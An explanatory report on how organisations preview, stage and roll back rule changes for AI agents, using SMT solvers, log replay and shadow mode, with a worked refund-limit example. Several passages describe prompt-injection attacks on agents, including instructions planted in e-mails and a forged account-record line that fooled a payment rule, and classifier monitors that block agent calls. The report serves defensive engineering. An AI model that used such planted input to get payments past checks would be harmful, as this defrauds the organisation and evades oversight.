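# Previewing, staging and rolling back policy changes for AI agents

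## What a policy change for an agent is, and why it is risky

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write code, move money and keep records. A policy is a rule, or a set of rules, that limits which tools an agent may use, with what values, in what order and with whose approval. When many agents share one policy, an edit to it changes what all of them can do from their next action onward. One wrong number can stop legitimate work across all the agents, or allow unwanted payments, messages and deletions.

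Software engineers have long dealt with risky changes by testing them in advance, releasing them in stages and going back to the previous version when something breaks. Each of these steps is harder with agents. An agent that is refused often tries another route, so a new rule changes which requests the agent makes as well as which ones are allowed. An agent's actions also have effects that remain after the rule that allowed them is rolled back.

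### Agents, tool calls and policy engines

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google, describes the loop on which agents run. A surrounding program gives the model its task and a record of what it has done so far. The model then outputs either a tool call or a signal that the task is complete. A tool is a function that gathers information, such as reading an e-mail, or causes a side effect, such as a bank transfer. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments. In *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, an AWS tutorial for Amazon's agent-hosting service, the tool is "process_refund" and its one argument is an amount in whole dollars. To refund $500, the agent outputs that name with the number 500.

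The model can affect outside systems only through such calls, which makes the call the obvious place for a control, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues. The component that does the work there is the policy engine. It sits outside the agent, evaluates each proposed call against the policy and returns a decision. (An agent that can write and run its own code may find a way around the engine, so the arrangement holds only if the organisation has closed off those routes.)

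In this report, a "policy" is a requirement that a machine can enforce once someone has specified it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) adopts this definition after listing other meanings of the word, including data-protection law, a polite tone of voice and the learned behaviour of a reinforcement-learning system.

Keeping the rules outside the agent lets security and compliance staff define them without modifying the agent's code, an advantage that AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises. But it also means that a single edit, by someone who may never have watched the agent work, applies to everything behind the engine.

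### The forms a policy takes

The weakest form of policy is prose in the prompt. The organisation writes "never refund more than $500" into the model's instructions for each task and relies on the model to comply, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service under a company's written policy. In the airline version, 66.3% of the record-changing calls made by a 26-billion-parameter open model broke the policy, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause on customer confirmation. Breaches can also be hard to see. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) ran the small model gpt-4o-mini on the same airline tasks, and in 78% of the failures observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. These models are weak by the standards of late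 2026, and stronger ones do better. Coded checks rejected at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with gpt-4o-mini, compared with 43 of 250 with gpt-5.2. But even with a stronger model, adding a sentence to the prompt slightly changes the odds of many actions, and nobody can list the decisions it will alter.

Fixed permissions, by contrast, are easy to read but blunt, because an agent either has a tool or lacks it. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. Using it is right when the user has asked to refund last week's sender, but it is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed permission has to allow both uses or forbid both.

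Coded rules on tool calls also test the arguments. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that questions about what an agent may do usually concern details such as the recipient, the amount of money or the class of record. The rule in the AWS tutorial is one line of Cedar, the company's open-source policy language, and permits a refund when the amount is below 1,000. A request for $500 goes through and a request for $2,000 does not. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a call overrides any rule permitting it.

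Other rules depend on the path, the sequence of steps the agent has taken so far. Tiffany and colleagues would let the refund agent send money only after it has listed the account's transactions, and then only to a sender and for an amount that appear in the past week's list. A fixed limit could not express this rule, because the agent learns the right recipient and amount partway through the task.

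Finally, a second model can check whether a condition is met. This suits conditions that are hard to code, such as whether an e-mail faithfully summarises a document. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses this method broadly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, and blocks calls that break a set of rules written in prose. Unlike prose in the agent's own prompt, these rules are enforced, because the classifier can block the call. But the classifier is still a model, and it can make mistakes that you can't predict by reading the rules.

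### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled *Policies on Paths*, offer a definition wide enough to compare most of these forms. They treat a policy as a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1].

A is the agent and what the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and risk class. P is the partial path, which consists of the steps completed so far, each with its type, input and output. The proposed next action is s, whose result is not yet known. Σ is shared organisational state, meaning facts that no single agent's path contains, for example, that another agent in the firm has already read one side of a confidential deal. The output is the probability that s would violate the policy.

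Fixed permissions are a special case. They return 0 or 1 based only on the agent's identity and the type of action, and ignore the path, the arguments and the shared state. The paper's abstract also calls prompts a special case, but its formal section says that prompting is "not a case at all". The formal section is more accurate. A prompt makes some paths less likely without evaluating any action, so there is no function to write down.

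An organisation usually has several policies in force, and the engine combines their outputs into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ).

Kaptein and colleagues read v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which strictly requires the violations to be independent of one another. The engine then lets the action pass, pauses it (for example, to ask a person) or blocks it, depending on thresholds that the organisation sets. A new rule that looks harmless alone can push ordinary work over a threshold, because the formula combines the scores from all the policies. For example, ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of about 0.40.

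The goal in this framework is to get as much useful work as possible from the fleet while keeping expected violations below a budget. The goal includes useful work because an engine could meet the budget by blocking everything, which would stop the fleet from doing any work.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company that two of the authors list as an affiliation. The implementation's scores indicate severity, but nobody has yet calibrated them against real violation rates. The paper also requires the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision. A model acting as judge does not obviously meet that requirement, and the paper handles this by counting the judge's call as one more step in the path. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a later framework, credits the paper with a clean account of path-dependence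 and adds two things it leaves open, a typology of constraints and a rule for where in the agent's loop to check each type.

Because policy changes "take effect across all agents immediately", the paper recommends starting a new policy in flag-only mode, in which the engine computes and logs its scores without acting on them. The organisation should then check the results against a representative sample of recorded paths before it switches on enforcement. Commercial engines support this kind of shadow mode; AWS names its two settings LOG_ONLY and ENFORCE.

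### Two kinds of error, and a refund agent

A policy can fail by blocking a legitimate action (a false denial) or by letting a harmful one through (a false permission). For a given method of judging, reducing one generally increases the other. In Claude Code's classifier, for example, the fast first stage, which Anthropic tuned to err toward blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first stage flags, cut false denials to 0.4% but raised false permissions to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 real cases.

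Coded rules also make both errors. Reddy and colleagues audited each of their rules and found that one on cancellations was right in all 161 of its blocks, while one on baggage was wrong in 40 of 42. Sometimes a sensible instruction is mistranslated into code. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn "authenticate the user before any action" into code, it blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. AWS's documentation contains a smaller error: the stated requirement is refunds of "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500.

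This report will return to the following invented example, in which all the numbers are made up. A company runs a refund agent that makes 1,000 refund requests a week. The old policy permits refunds up to and including $500. The company wants to lower the limit to $200, but a typing error would set it to $2,000.

| Amount requested | Requests a week | Old limit, $500 | Intended limit, $200 | Mistyped limit, $2,000 |
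|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most $200 | 900 | permit | permit | permit |
| Above $200, up to $500 | 80 | permit | deny | permit |
| Above $500, up to $2,000 | 15 | deny | deny | permit |
| Above $2,000 | 5 | deny | deny | deny |
| **Total permitted** | **1,000** | **980** | **900** | **995** |

A decision flip is a request on which the old and new policies disagree. The intended change flips 80 requests a week from permit to deny. The mistyped version flips only 15, from deny to permit, so a reviewer who only counted flips would think it was the safer change. Those 15 refunds would cost the company between $7,500 and $30,000 a week.

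Tightening a rule causes different errors from loosening it. Tightening only adds denials, so the new errors it can directly cause are false denials. The company learns of these fairly soon because customers complain and tasks stall. Loosening a rule adds permissions, some of which may be wrong, and a refund that should not have gone out looks like any other successful refund in the logs. At 15 a week, about two a day, such refunds could go unnoticed for some time.

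A flip may still be correct, though. Whether the 80 new denials are false depends on whether those customers were owed their money and whether the company wants a person to handle such cases. We can't determine either from the amounts.

The text of an edit also doesn't always make clear whether the policy becomes looser or stricter. In an AWS example, a bulk discount applied to large orders unless they contained limited-edition products. An editor then added a condition so that the exception covered limited-edition orders only above 200 units. The longer rule looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which didn't qualify for the discount before, now does.

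The refund company also plans a second new rule that bars the agent from sending e-mail outside the company once it has opened a customer's identity documents. This rule depends on the path, so the engine must record for each task whether the agent has opened the documents. If one agent opens them and another sends the mail, that record must be kept in the shared state. Although the rule can only tighten the policy and its purpose is sound, it also blocks e-mail to the customer, whose address is outside the company. An agent that checks a passport before approving a refund could no longer e-mail the customer about it, and a table of refund amounts would not show this problem.

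### Previewing, exposing and withdrawing a change

Managing a policy change involves three tasks, which need different tools and evidence. Previewing means forecasting, before the change takes effect, how it will affect decisions, the agents' behaviour, people and outside systems. Staging means enforcing the change on a small part of the fleet first and expanding it only while the measurements stay acceptable, which limits the harm from mistakes the preview missed. Rolling back means returning to a baseline version that the organisation has designated as known to be good.

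To withdraw a policy change, the organisation must know what the baseline contained. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, says an agent release can include prompts, runtime images, tools, permissions and approval policies. A rule restored without the tool definitions it was written for may no longer work as it did. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore make each definition of an action permanent once issued, and link every logged decision to the version that governed it.

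Even a perfect rollback of the policy affects only future decisions. Suppose the company finds the $2,000 limit after a week and restores $500. The next request for $1,200 will fail, but the 15 refunds already paid will stay paid. Getting the money back takes new actions, such as a charge or a letter to the customer, and these may not succeed. Such actions, usually called compensation, offset the payment without erasing it. How much can be recovered depends on what the agent did. When Anthropic graded harmful agent actions for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its ten-point scale ran from overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible, through deleting rows from a production database at 7, to leaking a company's entire source code at 10. A mistaken tightening also leaves effects behind. If the $200 limit proves too strict and the company lifts it, someone must also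 find and reopen the cases the agent has already refused.

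## Comparing the old and new policy by formal analysis

Rolling back a policy does not reverse refunds that an agent has already paid, so it is best to catch the $2,000 typing error before any agent uses the new policy. When both versions of a policy exist as code, an organisation can catch such an error without any traffic. It treats each version as a mathematical condition on requests and has a program search for a request on which the two disagree.

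### Two questions for a solver

The program is a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Given a logical formula whose variables stand for numbers, text and so on, an SMT solver tries either to find values that make the formula true or to prove that no such values exist. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, set out the procedure for cloud access policies. Each policy becomes a formula that is true of exactly the requests it permits. The solver then looks for a request that satisfies

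new ∧ ¬old (permitted by the new policy and not by the old),

and for one that satisfies

old ∧ ¬new (permitted by the old policy and not by the new).

If any request satisfies the first formula, the edit loosens the policy for at least that request, and if any request satisfies the second, the edit tightens it for at least that one. An edit can therefore only loosen the policy, only tighten it, do both, or do neither.

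| Newly allowed requests? | Newly denied requests? | Outcome | An edit to the $500 refund limit that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent | "At most 500" becomes "not above 500" |
| No | Yes | Stricter | The limit becomes $200 |
| Yes | No | Looser | The limit becomes $2,000 |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable | The limit becomes $200 for most customers and $1,000 for business accounts |

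The refund tool has one variable, the amount *a* in whole dollars, and the old policy is *a* ≤ 500. For the intended change, the first formula is *a* ≤ 200 and *a* > 500, which no number satisfies. The second is *a* ≤ 500 and *a* > 200, which 350 satisfies. The change is therefore stricter and affects only requests from $201 to $500. For the mistyped version, the first formula is *a* ≤ 2,000 and *a* > 500, which 1,200 satisfies, while the second has no solution. An administrator who meant to lower the limit can tell something is wrong from seeing that the new version permits a $1,200 refund that the old one refused, even without knowing how many such requests arrive.

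An ordinary test suite covers only the requests that somebody thought to include. In the bulk-discount example from AWS, a test with 300 limited-edition items would have passed both before and after the edit. A solver searches all possible orders, so it would have returned one like the 73-item order.

### From Margrave to the cloud providers

The method goes back at least to *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005). Verification normally checks a policy against stated properties, and organisations rarely have a complete list of those. In the paper's example, a company finds sensitive information on its public website. The administrator hurriedly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. Margrave, the tool presented in the paper, lists the changes without needing any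 stated properties.

Margrave uses decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver. A diagram branches on yes-or-no facts about a request, such as whether the requester is a student. Each path ends in one of four results: permit, deny, not applicable, or a marker for combinations of facts that the administrator has ruled out as impossible. Combining the old and new diagrams gives a third with sixteen possible results, one for each pair of old and new results. The user can therefore ask for only the requests that went from deny to permit, or check that an edit didn't change any decisions about a certain kind of record.

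In the paper's main example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave reports eight kinds of request that gain access under the new policy. Four of them involve the external grades that students receive, which teaching assistants were never meant to access, so a careful reader would notice the error. Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of a working conference-management system, which they represented with 50 yes-or-no variables. Loading the policy took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took 2 milliseconds. Margrave handled only part of XACML, the standard policy language of the time, and did not support complex conditions.

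Amazon later ran this kind of analysis on a much larger scale. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, which compares the policies that AWS customers write for their cloud resources. It represents each policy as a formula that joins all the "allow" statements with "or" and excludes anything that a "deny" statement matches. In one example, the first policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. The second policy lets everyone read the whole course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova finds that the second policy permits everything the first does and more, including access for people outside the university, because the "deny" rule covers only students.

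Wildcards in file names make this problem very hard in the worst case, but Zelkova solved 99% of a million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds each. AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It can return "unknown" when the solver runs out of time or the policy uses a feature that Zelkova doesn't support. A release process should treat "unknown" as a possible loosening, because the analysis hasn't ruled one out.

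Zelkova can also compare a policy with a fixed boundary that the organisation has written as a separate policy. The refund company could keep a boundary of $500 and check every new version against it. The $2,000 limit would fail that check even if the previous version had the same error, which a comparison of consecutive versions would miss.

AWS designed Cedar to support such analysis. According to *Cedar* (2024), rules can add and subtract whole numbers but multiply them only by a constant, and some restrictions on types exist to keep the translation into solver formulas tractable. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes this translation as sound, complete and decidable, which means that every difference the solver reports is real, that it misses none, and that the search always ends in principle. If the solver finds no request and no set of application data on which two policies differ,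 they are equivalent. The method covers the refund limit in the AWS tutorial because that limit is a Cedar rule.

### Comparing policies while an agent works

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison to AI agents. The system gives an agent a policy for each task, and a language model proposes updates to it as the agent learns more. An attacker could plant instructions in an e-mail that the agent reads, to make the model propose a permission the attacker wants. Before any update takes effect, a solver checks whether the new policy permits a tool call that the old one did not. If there is no such call, the system applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update requires approval from a person, a preset rule or an automatic setting.

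This reduces the four outcomes to two, because an incomparable update also adds at least one permission and so needs approval. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow without approval, a guarantee Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Progent as a whole cut the attack success rate on that benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, had already cut it to 2.5%. The result is not evidence that the solver's check stops attacks, because the approver in that experiment accepted every expansion to simulate a careless user.

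Shi and colleagues treat narrowing a policy as safe because it only removes permissions. That makes sense when defending against an attacker, but a company changing the policy for a whole fleet of agents can't assume it. The intended $200 limit only removes permissions, yet it could stop legitimate refunds. A release process could borrow the automatic check for loosening and have someone review each tightening for legitimate work it would block.

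### Can reviewers use the answer?

A solver's example shows that a difference exists but doesn't describe all of it. For the refund limit, the full difference is a simple range, but for policies with many wildcards it can be a long, unreadable expression. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool for making such differences readable. It computes the exact set of resources that one policy allows and the other doesn't, and has a language model write a shorter pattern for that set. It then measures how closely the pattern matches the set. If the match falls below a threshold the user chose, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

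The tool's user study had 41 unpaid participants, including graduate students and current and former software engineers, recruited through the researchers' own networks. On average, they rated their experience with AWS access policies at about 3 out of 5. In the policy-change review, they saw two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests, and had to list which paths had become accessible and which had become inaccessible. The correct answer to both was "none". In a separate audit task, they had to find everything allowed by a single policy with one broad statement among several restrictive ones.

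| Task | Correct with raw policy text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Change review: paths added | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 39 of 41 (95.1%) |
| Change review: paths removed | 16 of 41 (39.0%) | 38 of 41 (92.7%) |
| Audit: list everything allowed | 25 of 41 (61.0%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Audit: one allowed path outside a given folder | 29 of 41 (70.7%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) |

All the improvements except the last were statistically significant. The average time fell from 185.8 to 105.7 seconds for the change review and from 146.8 to 108.2 seconds for the audit. Participants rated the work less demanding (3.27 instead of 5.17 on a seven-point scale), and 36 of the 41 preferred the tool.

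Every participant did each task first with the raw text and then with the tool, on the same policies. The authors chose this order because the tool reveals the answers, but some of the improvement may come from seeing the policies a second time. They therefore treat the times as secondary evidence and estimate how much practice could have improved accuracy. On the one task without a significant improvement, wrong answers fell from 12 to 6, and the authors attribute that whole net gain to practice. If practice alone also halved the wrong answers in the change review, about 29 participants would have been right on each of its two parts, compared with the 39 and 38 observed. The estimate assumes that practice helps equally on different kinds of question, which the study didn't test, but practice would have to help far more than estimated to explain the whole gain.

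A more serious limitation for releasing policies is that the change review used a single pair of policies with no changes between them. The study shows that people reading raw text often see changes that aren't there, and that the tool mostly prevents this. It didn't test how often people would notice a dangerous permission in a long list of real changes.

The tool also compared 546 pairs, each consisting of a policy and an altered copy. The copy was looser in 302 pairs, stricter in 48, incomparable in 44 and equivalent in 126, and the solver ran out of time on the other 26. The model's short descriptions were less reliable for newly allowed requests, which are usually the more dangerous kind. Of 340 valid descriptions, 298 matched the exact set perfectly (within a limit on name length) and 25 had practically no overlap with it. The descriptions therefore need to be checked against the exact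 set, and the paper recommends accepting only perfect matches in a security review.

### Possible requests and actual ones

The solver covers every possible request but has no information about how often each one occurs. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers can count only the possible requests on which two policies differ. The intended refund change affects 300 whole-dollar amounts and the mistyped one affects 1,500, but in actual traffic the intended change affects 80 requests a week and the mistyped one affects 15. Measuring these frequencies requires records of what agents have done, which can, for example, be replayed under the new policy.

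Some of the differences a solver finds can't occur. Margrave first reported that a student could assign grades if the same person was also a member of the faculty. The user can exclude such cases by adding a constraint, here that nobody holds both roles. But a false constraint hides real problems. When the university let relatives of faculty members enrol in courses, the new role overlapped with an old one, because a professor's spouse may also be a professor. Someone has to update these constraints as the organisation changes.

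The comparison also can't show which version is right. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) describes how Martin and Xie used Margrave to generate tests. They altered a policy and collected the requests that got different decisions under the altered and original policies. A person still had to inspect each request and decide the correct answer.

### Rules that depend on the path

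The refund company's planned rule on identity documents needs two more variables. Let *d* be true if the agent has opened a customer's documents during the task, and *x* be true if an e-mail's recipient is outside the company. The new rule forbids sending an e-mail when both are true. A solver comparing it with the old policy would show that every outside e-mail sent after the documents were opened is newly denied. These include e-mails to the customer, so a reviewer who asks for an example with the customer as recipient will see that the rule wrongly blocks them.

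However, the solver treats *d* as a value that can be true or false, and the formula doesn't specify how *d* becomes true. Suppose the engine sets *d* when the agent uses the document viewer, but the agent can also read a passport through a search preview. The rule would fail to fire when the agent used the preview, but the result of the comparison would be the same. The formula also doesn't specify whether *d* resets between tasks or whether it becomes true when a different agent opens the documents.

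Answering these questions requires a model of the path that specifies which actions change which facts. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) presents a framework that represents a policy together with its changing environment and uses temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "at some earlier step". For an AI agent, such a model also needs an assumption about what the agent will do next. A model that allows every sequence of calls will include many that no agent would make, but its conclusions are no longer guaranteed if it allows only likely ones.

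Comparing single calls can also understate the effect of a denial. The mistranslated authentication rule from Yu and colleagues blocked the tools that perform authentication. A solver would have listed those tools among the newly denied calls, but it would not have reported that every conversation was stuck, because that follows from the order in which the calls must happen.

### Policies that start as prose

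A policy written in ordinary language has to be translated into a formula before formal analysis can compare it with another. When Vatsa, Patel and Eiers had GPT-4 write 47 cloud policies from loose descriptions, most results were incomparable to the intended policy, meaning they allowed some requests it refused and refused others it allowed. When the descriptions were in a stricter, code-like format, GPT-4 wrote a precise policy in most cases. GPT-4 is an old model, but a better one still can't recover a requirement that the description leaves out.

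*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to settle what the requirements mean before writing the policy. It breaks the requirements into small conditions, each linked to its source sentence, and a person or a second model approves them one at a time. From these conditions, the system calculates sets of minimum and maximum permissions. A language model then writes a Cedar policy, a solver checks it against both sets, and the model repairs any failure. On 200 cases with an independently prepared correct policy, the system's policy was equivalent to the correct one in 178 (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) when the same model wrote the policy directly.

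The solver's proof in this system is only as reliable as the conditions the reviewer approved. In the paper's running example, members of a band may download the band's unreleased album. One plausible translation checks whether the user has the role "band member", which would let a member of any band download the album. Once a reviewer has approved that translation, no later check can detect the mistake, because every check uses the same vocabulary.

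With this approach, when a requirement changes, the reviewer only has to recheck the conditions it affects. But the system then writes a new policy, which may also change the outcome of requests that the requirements leave open, so comparing the old and new policies with a solver is still worthwhile.

NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built for agents' tool calls, uses simpler checks and no solver. A language model reads each sentence of the policy and proposes rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list that people prepared. A program then checks that the tool accepts the argument the condition reads, that the condition can be satisfied, and that the rule doesn't block the tool that would satisfy it. These checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline policy and 7 of 53 for the retail policy. After the system also merged duplicates and dropped proposals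 that recurred too rarely across five attempts, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

The checks establish that each rule is free of the listed defects. Two rules can pass separately and still block each other's tools, as one constructed pair did. The checks also don't establish that a rule has the same meaning as the policy sentence it encodes. In a telecoms policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request became a ban on sending one *while* a bill was overdue, which is the only time it is appropriate. The rule was structurally sound, and the error was found only by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

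In tests, the surviving rules reduced the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 concerned two requirements that the compiler had never turned into rules. Comparing the old and new compiled policies will not reveal a requirement that is missing from both.

Some systems prove more than this. VeriGuard, by Yu and colleagues, proves that generated policy code satisfies a formal contract. But somebody has to write that contract for each policy, and a language model still converts the agent's data into the policy's inputs at runtime.

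Formal analysis is even less suited to rules that a model applies as judge, like those of Claude Code's classifier. A company could translate the written rules into formulas and compare those, but the classifier would still decide whether a call goes through. To find out what an edit to the rules does, the company has to run the classifier on examples of agents' actions.

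## Testing a new policy on recorded and live actions without enforcing it

Running a new policy on real requests shows how often each request occurs and how a model acting as judge will decide, which the solver cannot show. In replay, an organisation evaluates its agents' past requests under the proposed policy. Shadow mode does the same with live requests and logs the decisions without enforcing them. Either method produces a list of decision flips, each tied to a real request from an agent.

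### Replaying access logs at Google Cloud and Uber

Replay is an established method in access control for employees and ordinary software, where administrators mostly want to know whether removing a permission will break someone's work. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that works in four steps:

1. It retrieves the access attempts logged over the last 90 days.
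2. It evaluates each attempt under the current policies, including those inherited from higher levels of the organisation.
3. It evaluates each attempt again with the proposed policy in place.
4. It compares the two sets of results and lists the differences.

The second step is needed because the policy may have changed since the log recorded which attempts succeeded. Suppose that a month ago the refund company raised its limit from $300 to $500. The log shows a $400 request from two months ago as denied, and the proposed $200 limit would deny it too, so a comparison with the log would show no change. The current limit would allow the same request, so it is a flip.

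The tool reports each difference as access gained or access revoked, and adds "potentially" when it can't determine one of the two results. In the sample output in Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator*, a user would lose one permission on a project and might lose two others. Those two are uncertain because the person running the simulation wasn't allowed to read some of the relevant policies and group memberships. The output also lists eight removed permissions that the tool couldn't simulate.

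The tool covers only certain resources in six Google services, and only policies that grant access. Google Cloud offers a separate simulator for policies that deny it. A job that runs once a year will usually fall outside the 90 days. The tool also doesn't evaluate conditions attached to a permission, and it fails if the period contains more than 5,000 log entries. The refund company would run into the last two limits, because its rule is a condition on the amount and its agent makes 1,000 requests a week, or nearly 13,000 in 90 days.

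*Adding Determinism and Safety to Uber IAM Policy Changes* describes Uber's policy simulator. After an accidental policy change left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders, the company wanted policy editors to see a change's effects before it went live. The simulator builds two authorization engines, one with the current policies and one that includes the proposed change, and runs logged accesses through both. Neither engine controls any real access. The author of the change gets a report in about 30 seconds. A reviewer can refresh the report in case other changes have made it out of date, and can test several pending changes together.

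Uber automatically starts a simulation only when a change removes a permission, as about 10% of changes do. The company says many of the other changes could grant more access than intended. Past accesses are a poor test of such changes, because people and programs rarely attempt what they have never been allowed to do. The solver's search over all possible requests is a better check for a loosened rule.

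Uber also trims its logs to answer within a minute. It keeps 30 days of detailed accesses and 90 days of coarser ones, and it stores only the distinct combinations of actor, action and resource, not how often each occurred. That makes sense for preventing outages, since even a rarely used connection between two services may matter. It would be useless for the refund company, because all 1,000 weekly requests would be reduced to a single entry for the refund agent using the refund tool, without the amounts. Uber's simulator also can't yet handle policies that depend on attributes fetched at the time of the request, because the service that runs the simulation may not have access to those attributes.

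### Replaying the refund limit

Suppose instead that the refund company has logged every request in full, including the refused ones. Replaying one week of requests then gives the same flips as the earlier table. Under the intended $200 limit, 80 decisions flip to deny, and under the mistyped $2,000 limit, 15 flip to permit.

Replay also lets the reviewer open the 80 requests, look up what each customer was owed, and estimate how many of the denials would be wrong. The reviewer can't do this with the solver's example of a $350 request, because it has no customer or history attached.

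The replay shows the 15 flips only because the log includes requests that the old policy refused. If the company had logged only completed refunds, the week's log would contain 980 entries, all for $500 or less. The mistyped limit permits them all, so the replay would show no flips and the error would look harmless.

Replaying a coded rule gives the same decision the engine would have made live, as long as the inputs are the same. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested this on one deterministic rule checker and found that its decisions on 2,975 completed tool calls all matched its decisions in a simulated live run. A model acting as judge, however, may return different verdicts on the same call. A company replaying an edit to a judge's rules should therefore also run the old rules twice to see how many verdicts change without any edit.

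### Replay on recorded agent attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used replay to test rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. The recorded runs came from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of innocent-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. No agent ran during the study. A script turned each recorded call into a typed event, such as a payment or a deletion, and an existing program called MonPoly checked the events against the rules, which were written in temporal logic.

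The five main rules share one form. The rule for deletions and other destructive actions is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

which means that at every point, for every action *a*, if *a* is destructive then an approval for it must have come earlier. The other four cover payments, sending data out, switching off protections, and operating devices or changing settings.

| Recorded runs | Number | Runs in which a rule fired |
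|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |

The AgentDojo figures come from runs of GPT-4o, an old model. Only 123 of the runs were benign, so the 95% interval for the alarm rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. Even 22.0% is too high for a rule that blocks calls, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend these rules only for selecting runs for human review.

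They trace the alarms to the logs. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, which states the task at the start, so the user can't approve anything partway through. A rule that requires earlier approval therefore fires on every payment, deletion or outgoing message, and a list of forbidden tool names would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, where paying people is ordinary work, the five rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of benign runs. Logs from other agents can contain approvals. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose simulated users converse with the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained a user's permission before the agent changed a record.

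The rules could be more precise where the logs recorded more information. One refined rule fires on a payment only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data the agent has read. Compared with a rule that fires on every unapproved payment, it cut the alarm rate on benign banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but the detection rate fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The benign figures come from only 25 runs, but on 700 benign banking runs pooled from many models, the refinement removed 75 alarms.

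This refined rule had a weakness that replaying everyday traffic would never have revealed. When the researchers planted one line in the text the agent read, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker, 94% of the payments the rule had flagged counted as payments to a known payee. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted line stopped working, and detection and false alarms on the original logs stayed exactly the same. A company therefore needs recorded or constructed attacks in its test set as well as everyday traffic.

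The translation from log to events can also go wrong. The script looked for approvals by searching tool names for certain strings, including "ack", which also matched tools for the messaging service Slack. After the researchers fixed this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### What an agent log must hold

Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, the state before and after, and the trust domain (roughly, whether the information came from a source the organisation trusts). None of the three attack collections they examined records real times or structured states. Testing a policy change by replaying logged events also requires a few other records, such as the refused requests.

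| The log must hold | Why replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Every proposed call with its full arguments, including refused calls | The flips to permit are all among the calls the old policy refused |
| The decision, and the versions of the policy and tool definitions then in force | A changed decision may come from an earlier edit, or an argument may have changed its meaning |
| The outside facts the policy uses, as they stood at the time | A customer with a business account today may not have had one in March |
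| The agent, the task, and the order and time of the steps | The rule on identity documents depends on what the agent opened earlier in the task |
| Each approval, tied to an exact action, recipient and amount | Permission to refund $50 shouldn't count as permission to refund $450 |
| The source of each value | A payee's name from the account system deserves more trust than one from an e-mail |
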